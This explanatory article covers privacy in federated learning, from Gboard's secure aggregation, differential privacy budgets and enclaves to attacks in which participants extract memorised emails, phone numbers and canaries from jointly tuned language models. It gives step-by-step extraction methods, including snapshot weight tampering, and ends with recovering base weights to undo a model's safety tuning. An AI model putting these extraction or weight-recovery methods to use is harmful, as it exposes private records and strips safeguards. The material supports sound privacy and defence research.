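Secure aggregation gives the server only the total of the phones' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

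Suppose three phones have updates of 12, 30 and 7. Phones 1 and 2 share the mask 45, phones 1 and 3 share 80, and phones 2 and 3 share 23. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 137 becomes 37 and −96 becomes 4.

| Phone | Update | Mask 45 | Mask 80 | Mask 23 | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +45 | +80 | | 37 |
| 2 | 30 | −45 | | +23 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | | −80 | −23 | 4 |
| Total | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

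The server receives 37, 8 and 4. Any update from 0 to 99 could have produced each of these numbers with equal probability, but the masks cancel in the total. A real update contains millions of values, which the phone rounds to whole numbers before applying a separate mask to each. Each pair of phones generates all its masks from one short shared secret.

Phones often lose their connection. If phone 3 drops out before sending its update, the server gets 37 + 8 = 45 instead of 42, the true sum of the remaining updates. The extra 3 comes from phone 3's masks, which no longer cancel (80 + 23 = 103, or 3 after wrapping). Each phone therefore splits its mask secrets into shares in advance and distributes them among the other phones. If enough phones return their shares, the server can reconstruct the dropped phone's masks and subtract them.

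This repair creates a new weakness. If phone 3 was only slow and its 4 arrives late, the server can add back the masks it has just reconstructed and get 7, the phone's private update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask that each phone chooses alone. If phone 3's second mask is 50, it sends 54, and adding back the shared masks gives the server 57. The surviving phones help remove either a phone's shared masks or its private one, but never both. Against an honest-but-curious server, this works if more than half of the phones finish the protocol. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about which phones dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones.

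Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 phones and about a million values, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Exchanging several rounds of messages also takes time. Xu and colleagues found training notably slower with secure aggregation and used it for only two of their more than twenty models, those for Spanish in Spain and English in the US.

Secure aggregation does not protect the sum of the updates. If one person in the group typed a rare surname, the sum may include a change to the weights for that word, which shows the server that somebody typed it, though not who. The finished model may also have memorised the name, and anyone who receives the model can look for it.

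### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what the result can reveal, whoever examines it. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, give the definition that Google uses. Let M be the training procedure, including its random noise. Let D be the data on all the phones, and D′ the same data with one phone's contribution replaced by zeros. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

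Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One phone's data can therefore make any outcome at most e^ε times more likely, apart from a small allowance δ, which Google sets at one in ten billion. Together, ε and δ are called the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a particular phone took part in training. Studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 2.7 in a million with ε = 1, or about 2% with ε = 10. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach 73% with ε = 1 and near certainty with ε = 10.

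In the Google blog post *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) call a privacy budget of ε = 10 reasonable and ε = 1 strong. They add that auditing research suggests real models may leak less than the worst case allows. This is plausible, since real attackers rarely have the knowledge that the definition of differential privacy assumes. Still, the bound at ε = 10 rules out so little that most of the reassurance has to come from such audits.

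### Clipping and noise

Gboard's training achieves the bound in two steps. The phone first clips its update Δ to a maximum length C:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For British English, Xu and colleagues chose C = 5, so an update of length 20 shrinks to length 5 and one of length 3 stays the same. No phone can change the total by more than 5, however much its owner types or however unusual the text is.

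The server then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of C times a noise multiplier. The multiplier here was 7, so the standard deviation was 35 in every direction. One phone contributes at most 5, which is small compared with the noise, but 6,500 phones whose updates all point the same way can contribute up to 32,500. The model therefore learns common phrases and has trouble learning one person's address.

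Larger groups allow more noise at the same accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 500 phones a round with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same quality as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. Google's method also correlates the noise between rounds, so that later rounds cancel part of the noise added earlier. Its privacy guarantee doesn't require the server to pick phones at random, which helps because phones are only available while charging. The guarantee does depend on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between, which is why the timer is needed.

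The differential privacy guarantee covers everything a phone contributes to one training run, which is much stronger than covering a single sentence. Someone who types on two phones gets weaker protection. A phone that also helps train next year's model incurs additional privacy loss, and Google's figures exclude any privacy loss from the tuning and testing it does to choose a final version.

### The published budgets

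Google announced its first formal differential privacy guarantee in 2022, for a Spanish model with ε = 8.9. By February 2024, according to Xu and Zhang, it had launched more than 30 differentially private models in at least 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. To get ε below 1 for Brazilian Portuguese, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. McMahan, Xu and Zhang report that by May 2025 Google had replaced every remaining federated model that lacked a guarantee.

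The table shows some of the later launches they list, with Google's estimates of the number of phones available.

| Model | Phones (millions) | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Spanish, Mexico | 10.0 | 11.58 | 107,000 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 | 2.74 | 15 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 | 4.00 | 55 |
| Spanish, Argentina | 4.1 | 5.73 | 308 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 | 8.19 | 3,600 |

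"Differentially private" thus describes very different levels of protection within a single app. A larger population of phones generally strengthens the guarantee, but the number of training rounds and the spacing of each phone's turns also matter, which is why Mexico has a far weaker guarantee than Indonesia despite having more phones.

This scheme would not work for three hospitals, because noise large enough to hide one hospital's entire contribution would also obscure what the model is supposed to learn from them. They would have to protect individual patients' records instead. This is a different guarantee, and it requires every hospital to clip each patient's contribution to the model update and do its privacy accounting per patient.

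### Trusting the server

Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a provider that implements the mechanism correctly. The server adds the noise, so a dishonest server could leave it out. Secure aggregation would still hide the individual updates, but the server would have the exact total.

Distributed differential privacy tries to remove this dependence. Each phone adds a little noise before secure aggregation, so the server receives only a noisy total. Google used this for Android's text-selection feature, but Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Federated Learning in Practice* that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

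A server that creates fake clients can defeat both protections. In the three-phone example, suppose the server secretly controls phones 1 and 3 and has them submit zeros. The masks still cancel, and the total is 30, which is phone 2's update. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with an attack in which the server surrounds one real user with fakes, sends out a manipulated model, and reconstructs images and text from the user's update. The user's share of the noise offers little protection. If 1,000 phones are supposed to produce the noise together, one phone's share has only about 3% of the intended standard deviation.

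The server needs to misbehave in only a few rounds, so the final model still performs well. Running hundreds of fake devices takes money and access, but Boenisch and colleagues note that Google's own researchers once put 189 of them into live Gboard training for a research project. They also consider a small group of colluding employees a realistic threat. A cheaper attack may be possible, because phones cannot independently verify one another's identities and the server relays their keys. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that the server could impersonate the other participants during that exchange.

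Users can protect themselves from such a server if each adds enough noise to fully guarantee their own privacy, but this makes the model considerably worse. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that users who don't do this should take part only if they trust the server.

### Moving the training into enclaves

Since 2025, Google has been trying to make the server's behaviour checkable, using enclaves, hardware-isolated areas whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read. It began with a simpler task than training. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, describe how Gboard finds words missing from its dictionary:

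1. The phone encrypts the unknown words and attaches a list of the programs that may process them.
2. It checks that a public log contains those programs and the software of the service that manages the keys.
3. The key service, which itself runs in enclaves, releases the decryption key only to an enclave running a listed program.
4. The program counts the words, adds noise and releases only the common ones.

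The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. In the previous method, each phone added its own noise, which guaranteed only ε = 10 per day against a server that looked at individual reports. The new guarantee is ε = ln 3 per week, a factor of three. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to statistics on how people use generative AI.

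In September 2026, Google reported that it also trains Gboard models this way. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones no longer compute updates. They upload encrypted training data once, and a published program does all the training inside enclaves in Google's data centres. This system would not meet a 2019 definition of federated learning, which reflected the original idea that raw data must stay on the device. In 2024, Google's researchers had proposed a different definition, based on users' control over their data and over the programs that may process it.

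The change made training faster and the guarantee stronger. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Because the program already has all the uploads, it can space out each phone's turns. In a comparison over 5,000 rounds of English training, the maximum number of turns per phone fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between turns rose from 561 rounds to 1,822.

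Google then tested an English model on groups of 3.5 million phones. Typing speed held steady, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues report that the privacy budget, measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy, fell by two thirds, from 0.641 to 0.215. Judging by the conversions published for earlier models, this corresponds to a drop in ε from about 7.5 to about 4.

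Fake clients are much less useful against this design because the enclave adds the full amount of noise regardless of who sent the other uploads. The server's operator can't switch the noise off without changing the program, and the changed program would lose access to the decryption key. Users now have to trust the chips from AMD and Intel instead, and rely on someone competent to review the published programs. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads go into each round.

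Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, note that researchers regularly find side channels, which are ways of inferring an enclave's secrets from signs such as timing. They therefore run a new form of secure aggregation inside the enclave, so that individual reports stay private even if the enclave is broken. Google built this for statistics from SafetyCore, an Android safety service. Gboard's training program lacks this second layer because it has to decrypt each user's data to learn from it.

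### Large models and synthetic data

Gboard's proofreading feature uses a large language model, which Google does not train on phones. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, mainly because phones lack memory and computing power. The enclave system had reached 10 million parameters by September 2026. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference, Google's enclaves run a model with 4 billion parameters, but they use it to analyse data, which takes far less computing than training.

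Google fine-tunes its proofreading model on synthetic data. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) explains that Google's Gemini model writes text resembling phone messages and inserts typical mistakes, producing pairs of faulty and correct sentences. A small model, trained on users' typing with differential privacy, scores how closely each example resembles real typing. Another model, fitted to the results of live tests, converts the scores into a weight for each example in fine-tuning. The large model is never trained on users' actual messages.

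Pretraining the small models on synthetic text instead of ordinary web text improved their next-word accuracy by a relative 22.8%. But Xu and Zhang say private training on real typing still improves these models significantly and remains critical before launch.

### Who can read the model?

Neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy restricts access to the weights. In the original system, thousands of phones receive the current model in every round, and the finished model then goes to everyone who uses the keyboard in the model's language. McMahan, Xu and Zhang's data privacy guarantee also covers the intermediate models sent to phones, so a user who extracts one gets its weights but learns little about other users.

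Google loses very little by sending the model's weights to phones. The model has to run there anyway, because suggestions must appear as people type. The largest version takes up about 26 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Google has published the model's architecture, and much of its pretraining text is public. A rival could save some work by copying the model, but would still need millions of its own users to train the next version.

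The loss would be far greater with a costly large model such as GPT-3, which has about 27,000 times as many parameters. If the company in the hospital example adopted every protection in Gboard's original system, the patients' notes would be much safer, but it would still have given its product to every hospital.

Google's two newer methods avoid this during training, although Google adopted them for other reasons. With synthetic data, the large model can stay in the data centre while phones train a small one. With enclaves, phones send data and don't need to receive a model. The training program must be public, but the operator can load unpublished information into it at run time, which could in principle include a secret base model. Google still sends the finished keyboard models to phones. A company that offered its tuned model only as an online service could keep the weights secret, provided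 the enclaves could train a model thousands of times larger than Gboard's.

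## What participants can extract from a jointly tuned model

Clients in a federated project don't see one another's updates, but each receives the shared model. A curious client, such as a hospital, can prompt that model as often as it likes, read the model's probabilities for each word, or change the weights and observe how the output changes. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the combined updates still go into the model that everyone receives. A client can therefore attack the shared model without the individual update that the gradient attacks described earlier require.

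### Memorisation and prompting with a prefix

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. The model does this mostly by learning patterns that hold across many texts, but no such pattern predicts a telephone number, so it can get the digits right only by storing them. If one hospital's notes contain "Call Mrs Keller's daughter on" followed by a number, another hospital can type those words into the jointly tuned model and read what follows. A model that hadn't stored the number would have about one chance in ten billion of guessing ten digits.

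Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, use a standard definition of memorisation. A model has memorised a passage s if the training data contain a prefix p followed by s, and the model, given p, outputs s word for word when it always chooses its most probable next token. They set s at 50 tokens and tried prefixes of 10 to 500 tokens. Longer prefixes extracted more text, and passages that occurred several times in the training data were easier to extract. They also counted near-copies, since a passage with one wrong word can still reveal a diagnosis.

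### Recovering other clients' emails

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, tested the belief that averaging many clients' models leaves only general knowledge. They simulated four clients, one of them an attacker, over 60 rounds. The models were Llama versions with 1, 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each client trained on emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit comments or US court cases, and went through its examples only once to limit memorisation.

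In the plain attack, the attacker generates text with the current model. Given only the start-of-text marker, the 8B Llama model produced 30 texts after the last round, and 4 contained sensitive details that exactly matched the Enron training data. Given the first 80% of each of 100 training emails, it completed 10 with exactly matching details. The attack still worked with the first 30% of each email, though less well.

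These figures somewhat overstate what an attacker would learn. Guo and colleagues found the matches by comparing the output with the training data. A real attacker doesn't have that data, so they would have 30 plausible emails and no sure way to pick out the 4. Several of the published examples are also automated messages or company-wide notices, which an email archive may hold in many near-identical copies. The results of a manual check are more worrying. Among the best 30% of completions by the 8B model, 44 of 118 personal details (names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates and links) were correct after round 60, up from 14 of 84 after round 3.

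Larger models leaked more. The table gives results for the 80% prompts on Enron emails. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's ending matches the true one, from 0 to 1.

| Llama model | Mean ROUGE-L, all rounds | Completions above 0.95, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.130 | 1.0% |
| 3B | 0.162 | 1.2% |
| 8B | 0.181 | 1.5% |
| 13B | 0.191 | 2.0% |

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size, because the 13B model belongs to an older Llama generation. But the two larger models leaked more even though they were trained at a lower learning rate, which would normally reduce memorisation.

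The stronger attack compares the new model a client receives each round with the previous one. If some client has just trained on a text, the probabilities of that text's tokens should have risen since the previous round, even where another token is still more likely. The attacker computes the rise Δ in each candidate token's probability, then multiplies the token's current probability by a weight proportional to e^(Δ/τ), where the constant τ sets how strongly the rise counts.

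Suppose the prompt is "The patient was referred to Dr". Between rounds 20 and 21, the model's probability for "Smith" falls from 50% to 45%, and its probability for "Okafor" rises from 10% to 30%. The plain attack would still favour "Smith". With τ = 0.1, the weights are e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 for "Smith" and e² ≈ 7.4 for "Okafor". Multiplying the round 21 probabilities by these weights gives scores of 0.27 and 2.2, so the attacker picks "Okafor" about eight times as often.

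This increased leakage by about 10% when the attacker started from nothing. For the 8B model with 80% prompts, the paper's results section reports a gain of 13.4%, but its introduction reports 21.4%. It made little difference on Reddit comments, which are short and contain few names. The gains are modest, but the attacker needs only enough extra disk space to store one more model.

### Old snapshots and deliberate tampering

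In large federations, only some clients take part in each round, and the model gradually forgets the data of those who sit out. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2026), Rashid, Dasu and colleagues therefore had their attacker save snapshots of the model during training. They simulated 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 700 rounds. Some clients, the victims, held sentences containing canaries, which are planted secrets, in this case invented phone numbers, card numbers, email addresses and street addresses. The 200 different canaries were hidden in a large collection of Wikipedia text, and in some tests the victims held many copies of each.

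The attack rests on an observation about where models store odd strings. Ordinary English changed all of GPT-2's layers about equally, while card numbers and the like mainly changed certain sublayers near the end of the network. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It tunes one copy of the base model on ordinary sentences and another on the same sentences plus made-up secrets, and records how the sensitive layers change in each.
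2. It compares every saved snapshot with the two copies. If a snapshot resembles the copy with secrets, a victim probably took part in that round. With one victim, this test found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it flagged were correct.
3. It pushes the sensitive layers of those snapshots further in the direction in which they had already moved. This makes the model more confident about the stored secrets and barely affects ordinary text.
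4. It types the words that precede a secret and takes the three likeliest completions.

The attacker can do all of this after training, without breaking the protocol. A malicious client can also mix its altered snapshots into the updates it sends, so that the shared model keeps relearning the victims' secrets. The table shows how many of the 200 canaries each version of the attack recovered. In the last column, the server also passes the victims' individual updates to the attacker.

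| Model | Snapshots altered after training | Altered updates sent during training | Altered updates and a helpful server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 125 | 137 | 142 |
| GPT-2 | 111 | 124 | 139 |
| BERT | 88 | 95 | 110 |

Rashid and colleagues' headline figure of 71% refers to the 142 canaries recovered from Gemma with the server's help. A client acting alone still recovered 137. The attacker knew the exact words before each secret, but this is realistic for forms and automatic messages, and the attack still recovered many canaries when the prompts were rephrased. With the server's help, it also recovered 80 of 125 sensitive passages from real Enron emails.

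The evidence on membership inference is weaker. With BERT, the attack on the final model correctly flagged 49 of the 200 canaries as training data, but wrongly flagged 67 of 200 similar sentences that no client had used. The attack on the snapshots flagged 69 canaries and 62 of the other sentences. The attack on the final model was therefore worse than guessing, and the attack on the snapshots was only slightly better than guessing. Even the strongest version, which found 122 canaries, wrongly flagged 87 of the other sentences.

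Snapshots matter less in a group of three hospitals that all take part in every round, because each hospital's data has little time to fade from the model between updates. But anything the model learned during tuning must have come from one of the three, so a hospital that finds a leaked detail can rule out its own notes and narrow the source to the other two.

### What an attacker gains from holding the weights

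A hospital can prompt the tuned model with a prefix without having the weights. If it could reach the model only through the company's website, though, the company could filter phone numbers out of the answers or close the account, as it could with a customer suspected of distillation. With a copy on its own machines, the hospital can run millions of prompts overnight without the company knowing.

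The stronger attacks require more than the model's text output. Guo and colleagues' attacker compares token probabilities from two successive models, and Rashid and colleagues' attacker edits the weights directly. A company that kept the weights to itself and offered only text from the final model would block both. A client that does receive the weights can store enough of them for an attack. Rashid and colleagues estimate that their attacker needs about 48 gigabytes for 700 rounds with Gemma, since it can save just the sensitive layers of the suspicious snapshots. A hospital that leaves the project keeps its snapshots and can try new attacks on them as they are developed.

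Giving every client the weights therefore puts both the patients' data and the company's product at greater risk. Weight privacy would only partly protect the patients, because the model can still output a memorised number in an ordinary answer.

### How far LoRA reduces memorisation

Bossy and colleagues tested whether a model memorizes less private data when clients train only a small adapter. They simulated three clients, each with a different set of medical questions, and mixed in real patient records from the i2b2 research collection. Thirty percent of those records appeared ten times. The clients trained either all the weights or rank-16 LoRA adapters for five rounds.

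LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten across Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The effect was large for Llama 2 and much smaller for Mistral. Accuracy on medical exams fell by no more than 1.8 percentage points, and for Mistral it rose slightly. Bossy and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but only with all the data in one place. LoRA cut that model's near-copy score from 0.55 to 0.17 on legal texts, but only to 0.50 on financial texts.

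The adapter's rank makes an enormous difference. This table is for Llama 3.2 3B, again with all the data in one place.

| LoRA rank | Exact copies, records seen once | Exact copies, records seen ten times | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1024 | 0.63% | 50% | 53.0% |

A low rank thus hinders fellow clients as well as a server that tries to read text from gradients, but it isn't a dependable defence on its own. In the rank comparison, the model nearly reproduced 6% of the repeated records at rank 16, but in the paper's tests of other defences, the same model tuned with LoRA nearly reproduced 29% to 42% of them. Different training settings probably explain the gap, since Bossy and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen learning rate can cause substantial memorisation even with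 LoRA.

Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, at rank 32. The 1B and 3B models leaked little throughout, the 8B model began to leak later in training, and the 13B model leaked soon after training began. Because the small models' training loss stayed high, they concluded that LoRA protects privacy by making the model learn less. This seems to contradict Bossy and colleagues, who found that LoRA hardly reduced performance, but the two teams measured performance differently. Memorising training texts lowers training loss, so a higher loss may partly reflect the memorisation that LoRA prevented. Exam accuracy is a better measure of whether LoRA makes the model less useful to the hospital.

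The successful attacks are consistent with the finding that LoRA helps. Rashid and colleagues trained Gemma with LoRA at rank 16, as Bossy and colleagues did, and still recovered 125 of 200 canaries without interfering in training. But their clients trained for 700 rounds instead of five, and their attacker only had to guess a short secret within three tries, rather than reproduce 50 tokens exactly. LoRA makes long verbatim copying much rarer under moderate training, but a determined participant can still extract phone numbers.

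### Other defences against fellow clients

Rashid and colleagues compared several defences on the Enron emails. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Defence | Secrets recovered, of 125 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Encrypted aggregation | 64 | 67.3 |
| Removing sensitive strings before training | 41 | 55.3 |
| Damping the neurons that store secrets | 38 | 68.3 |
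| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 46 | 74.8 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 29 | 87.7 |
| Removing strings and damping neurons | 29 | 69.5 |

Encrypted aggregation barely helped, as expected, and it would also hide a malicious client's altered updates from the server. Removing sensitive strings takes little compute and didn't harm the model, but the search patterns found them in only about 47% of the passages. Combining removal with damping protected as well as differential privacy at ε = 2 and did much less damage to the model, but it offers no guarantee for secrets the patterns miss.

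Guo and colleagues found that a penalty for moving far from the original model reduced leakage but made the training data harder to learn. A version of Llama trained to refuse harmful requests leaked less than the ordinary version, but still leaked. Clipping gradients looks more promising. When Bossy and colleagues clipped them to a maximum length of 0.0001 instead of 1, without adding noise, near-copies of repeated records fell from 42% to 9% and accuracy rose slightly.

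### Differential privacy with two matrices

Hospitals can protect their records from the server and from one another if each adds its own noise before anything leaves the building. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, argue that LoRA is badly suited to this because its two matrices are multiplied together. If ξ_B and ξ_A are the noise on B and A, the layer's correction becomes

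(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B·A + B·ξ_A + ξ_B·ξ_A

Each entry of the last term is a sum of r products of two noise values. If the noise has standard deviation σ, each entry has standard deviation √r·σ², while noise added directly to a full matrix has standard deviation σ. Sun and colleagues calculate that one of their tasks needs σ = 0.99 for ε = 6. At rank 8, the last term is then about 2.8 times as large as the noise in full fine-tuning. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because in actual training the learning rate and batch size shrink the noise at each step, and they shrink a product of two noise values far more than a single one.

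FFA-LoRA freezes A at its random starting values and trains only B. If ξ_B is the privacy noise added to B, the noisy update is BA + ξ_B·A, which avoids multiplying noise in B by noise in A. Freezing A also halves the communication and corrects an error in averaging. Suppose B and A are single numbers, and one client returns B = 1 and A = 3 while another returns B = 3 and A = 1. Both products are 3, but a server that averages B and A separately gets 2 × 2 = 4. When all clients share the same fixed A, averaging B gives the correct average update.

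Sun and colleagues tested both methods with three clients on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model. On MNLI, a task with three possible answers, ordinary LoRA scored 33.8% at ε = 1, which is no better than guessing, while FFA-LoRA scored 75.1%. On three other tasks, FFA-LoRA led by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

Later results make the failure on MNLI look unusual. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues ran the same task at ε = 1 with a smaller RoBERTa, a different optimiser and less lopsided data. LoRA scored 79.9% and FFA-LoRA 81.1%. In *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024), where the server adds the noise after combining the updates, ordinary LoRA was more accurate than FFA-LoRA. Freezing A seems most useful when each client adds its own noise and the clients' data differ sharply, as would probably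 be the case for three hospitals that don't trust the server.

Freezing A limits the adapter, because B can only recombine A's initial random directions. It also leaves the term ξ_B·A, which *DEeR* (2024) found kept growing from round to round when clients trained ordinary LoRA adapters on endoscopy images. Liu and colleagues instead alternate between training B and A, so that the two never receive fresh noise at the same time, and smooth the noisy gradients. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, their method scored 60.7% at ε = 1, against 39.3% for FFA-LoRA and 30.2% for LoRA. On MNLI it gained only about one point over FFA-LoRA. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) replaces the fixed alternation with a choice for each layer.

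All these guarantees weaken when the same secret appears in several records. If a phone number occurs in ten notes, a bound of ε = 1 per note gives only ε = 10 for the number. Of the 125 sensitive passages that Rashid and colleagues picked out of the Enron emails, about 29% occurred twice, 18% three times and 7% more than three times. Patient details also recur across hospital notes. Removing duplicates before training helps, and the repetition is another reason to measure privacy loss per patient.

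## Apple's adapter toolkit: why adapters need the base weights

Even with the defences against fellow clients, every client still holds the whole base model. LoRA doesn't change this because, although the hospital trains only a small adapter, the right change to that adapter depends on the frozen weights around it.

### A two-layer example

Take a model with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one number. The frozen weights are 2 in the first layer and 3 in the second. The hospital adds a trainable correction c to the first layer, just as LoRA adds BA to W, and leaves the second layer alone:

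h = (2 + c)·x

y = 3·h

The correction starts at zero. Suppose the input x is 1, the correct output is 10, and the loss is ½(y − 10)². A training step has two halves:

1. **Forward.** The first layer gives h = 2 and the second gives y = 6. The output is 4 too low.
2. **Backward.** The loss changes with y at a rate of 6 − 10 = −4. Any change in h changes y three times as much, so the rate at h is 3 × −4 = −12. Since x is 1, the gradient for c is also −12.

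With a step size of 0.05, c rises to 0.6 and the output to 7.8.

Both halves use the second layer's weight, although the hospital never trains it. If the hospital didn't have that weight and guessed −3, it would calculate an output of −6 and a gradient of 48. It would then lower c to −2.4, and the real model's output would drop to −1.2, much further from 10 than before.

In a real model, the numbers become matrices. Let δ stand for the rate at which the loss changes with a layer's output. If each layer were a single matrix, the signal reaching the first of 32 layers would be

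δ₁ = W₂ᵀ · W₃ᵀ · … · W₃₂ᵀ · δ₃₂

The gradient for an adapter in the first layer therefore depends on the frozen weights of the other 31. The gradient for an adapter in the last layer doesn't have to pass back through the earlier layers, but the adapter's input still comes from all of them. The hospital can save memory by not computing gradients for the frozen weights, but it needs those weights to do the training by itself.

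### What Apple sent to developers

In 2025, Apple released the Foundation Models framework, which lets app developers use the language model built into Apple's phones, tablets and computers. Create with Swift's *Exploring the Foundation Models framework* says this model has about 3 billion parameters, the same size as the on-device model Apple described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024).

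Developers could also train LoRA adapters for this model on their own machines. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the toolkit contained sample training code, programs for packaging a finished adapter, and "model assets" for one version of the system model. The assets included the base model, which developers loaded from a folder and used to generate text to test their set-up before training. They also received a smaller "draft" model, which speeds up the main model by proposing words for it to check.

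The hardware requirements were modest: a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 32 gigabytes of memory, or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. In *Training Custom Adapters*, a developer reports using a laptop with only 24 gigabytes to train an adapter on the format of play scripts, which took about 69 minutes with the toolkit's sample data. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and 5,000 or more for a complex one, so a hospital with 30,000 notes would have had more than enough.

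A finished adapter took up about 160 megabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the base model takes about 6 gigabytes, nearly 40 times as much. Apple recommended keeping adapters on a server and having each user's device download the one it needed.

Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model because it was trained against that version's weights. In the two-layer example, c would settle at about 1.33 after full training, which gives the correct output of 10. If the model's owner then changed the second layer's weight from 3 to 4, the same c would give 13.3. Apple released two test versions of the toolkit and one full version, and developers had to train a separate adapter for each model version they wanted to support. In August 2025, some developers found that a new test version of macOS refused adapters that had trained without errors, because the toolkit still contained an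 older base model.

### Protection by contract

Apple relied on its contracts to protect the base model once it was on a developer's computer. Developers had to join Apple's developer programme and accept separate terms for the toolkit. When one developer's download failed, an Apple engineer told them to check that they had accepted the latest general developer agreement (*Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's forum).

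The Apple (2025) version of that agreement defines adapters and limits them to purposes that Apple's acceptable-use rules permit. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* also required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model, so they had to retrain them for contractual as well as technical reasons.

In the general agreement, Apple keeps ownership of its software and grants developers a limited, revocable licence that they cannot pass on. Unless Apple allows it, they may not redistribute the software, reverse-engineer it or make derivative works from it. They also may not use an Apple model's output to train another AI model. This rules out distillation, which keeping the weights secret can't prevent.

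Some of this wording may be newer than the toolkit, since AppleMagazine (2026) reports that Apple revised the agreement on 8 June 2026. The toolkit's own terms probably also differed from the general agreement in places. For example, the agreement bars developers from running Apple's development kits on other makers' computers, but the toolkit page allowed Linux machines.

Such a contract deters a company that earns its income from iPhone apps and could lose its developer account. It is a much weaker deterrent to someone who gets a copy from a careless developer and has signed nothing. Apple also risked less than most model owners would, because the weights already had to be on customers' devices for the model to run there, though the toolkit presumably made them much easier to extract.

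The arrangement protected the developer's data better than Apple's weights. Training ran on the developer's own hardware and no step required sending examples to Apple, so no server received gradients it could use to reconstruct them. The app's users did receive the adapter, however, and could try to extract memorised text from it. The general agreement also forbids using Apple's software to handle identifiable health information without Apple's written permission, which would have been an obstacle for a hospital.

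In June 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum whether there would be a toolkit for the next operating systems. The reply, in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." Apple gave no reason there, and the toolkit page adds only that version 26.0.0 is the last and doesn't work with OS 27 or later.

Developers can still put a tuned model in an app. At Apple's 2026 developer conference, Apple engineer Christopher Webb announced that the framework would now work with nearly any language model, on the device or on a server. A developer can therefore tune a model with public weights and connect that instead.

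### Recovering a base model from its tuned versions

A company could try to keep its base model private by doing the tuning itself and releasing only the tuned model. With LoRA, the company can easily add the correction BA to the base weights W and deliver the merged matrix. A hospital that receives this matrix cannot tell which part of it is W.

Several hospitals might be able to recover the base weights by pooling their merged models. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered base weights almost exactly from a handful of merged models. They were mainly concerned with safety, because a developer may publish only the version of a model that it has trained to refuse dangerous requests, assuming that nobody can recover the original.

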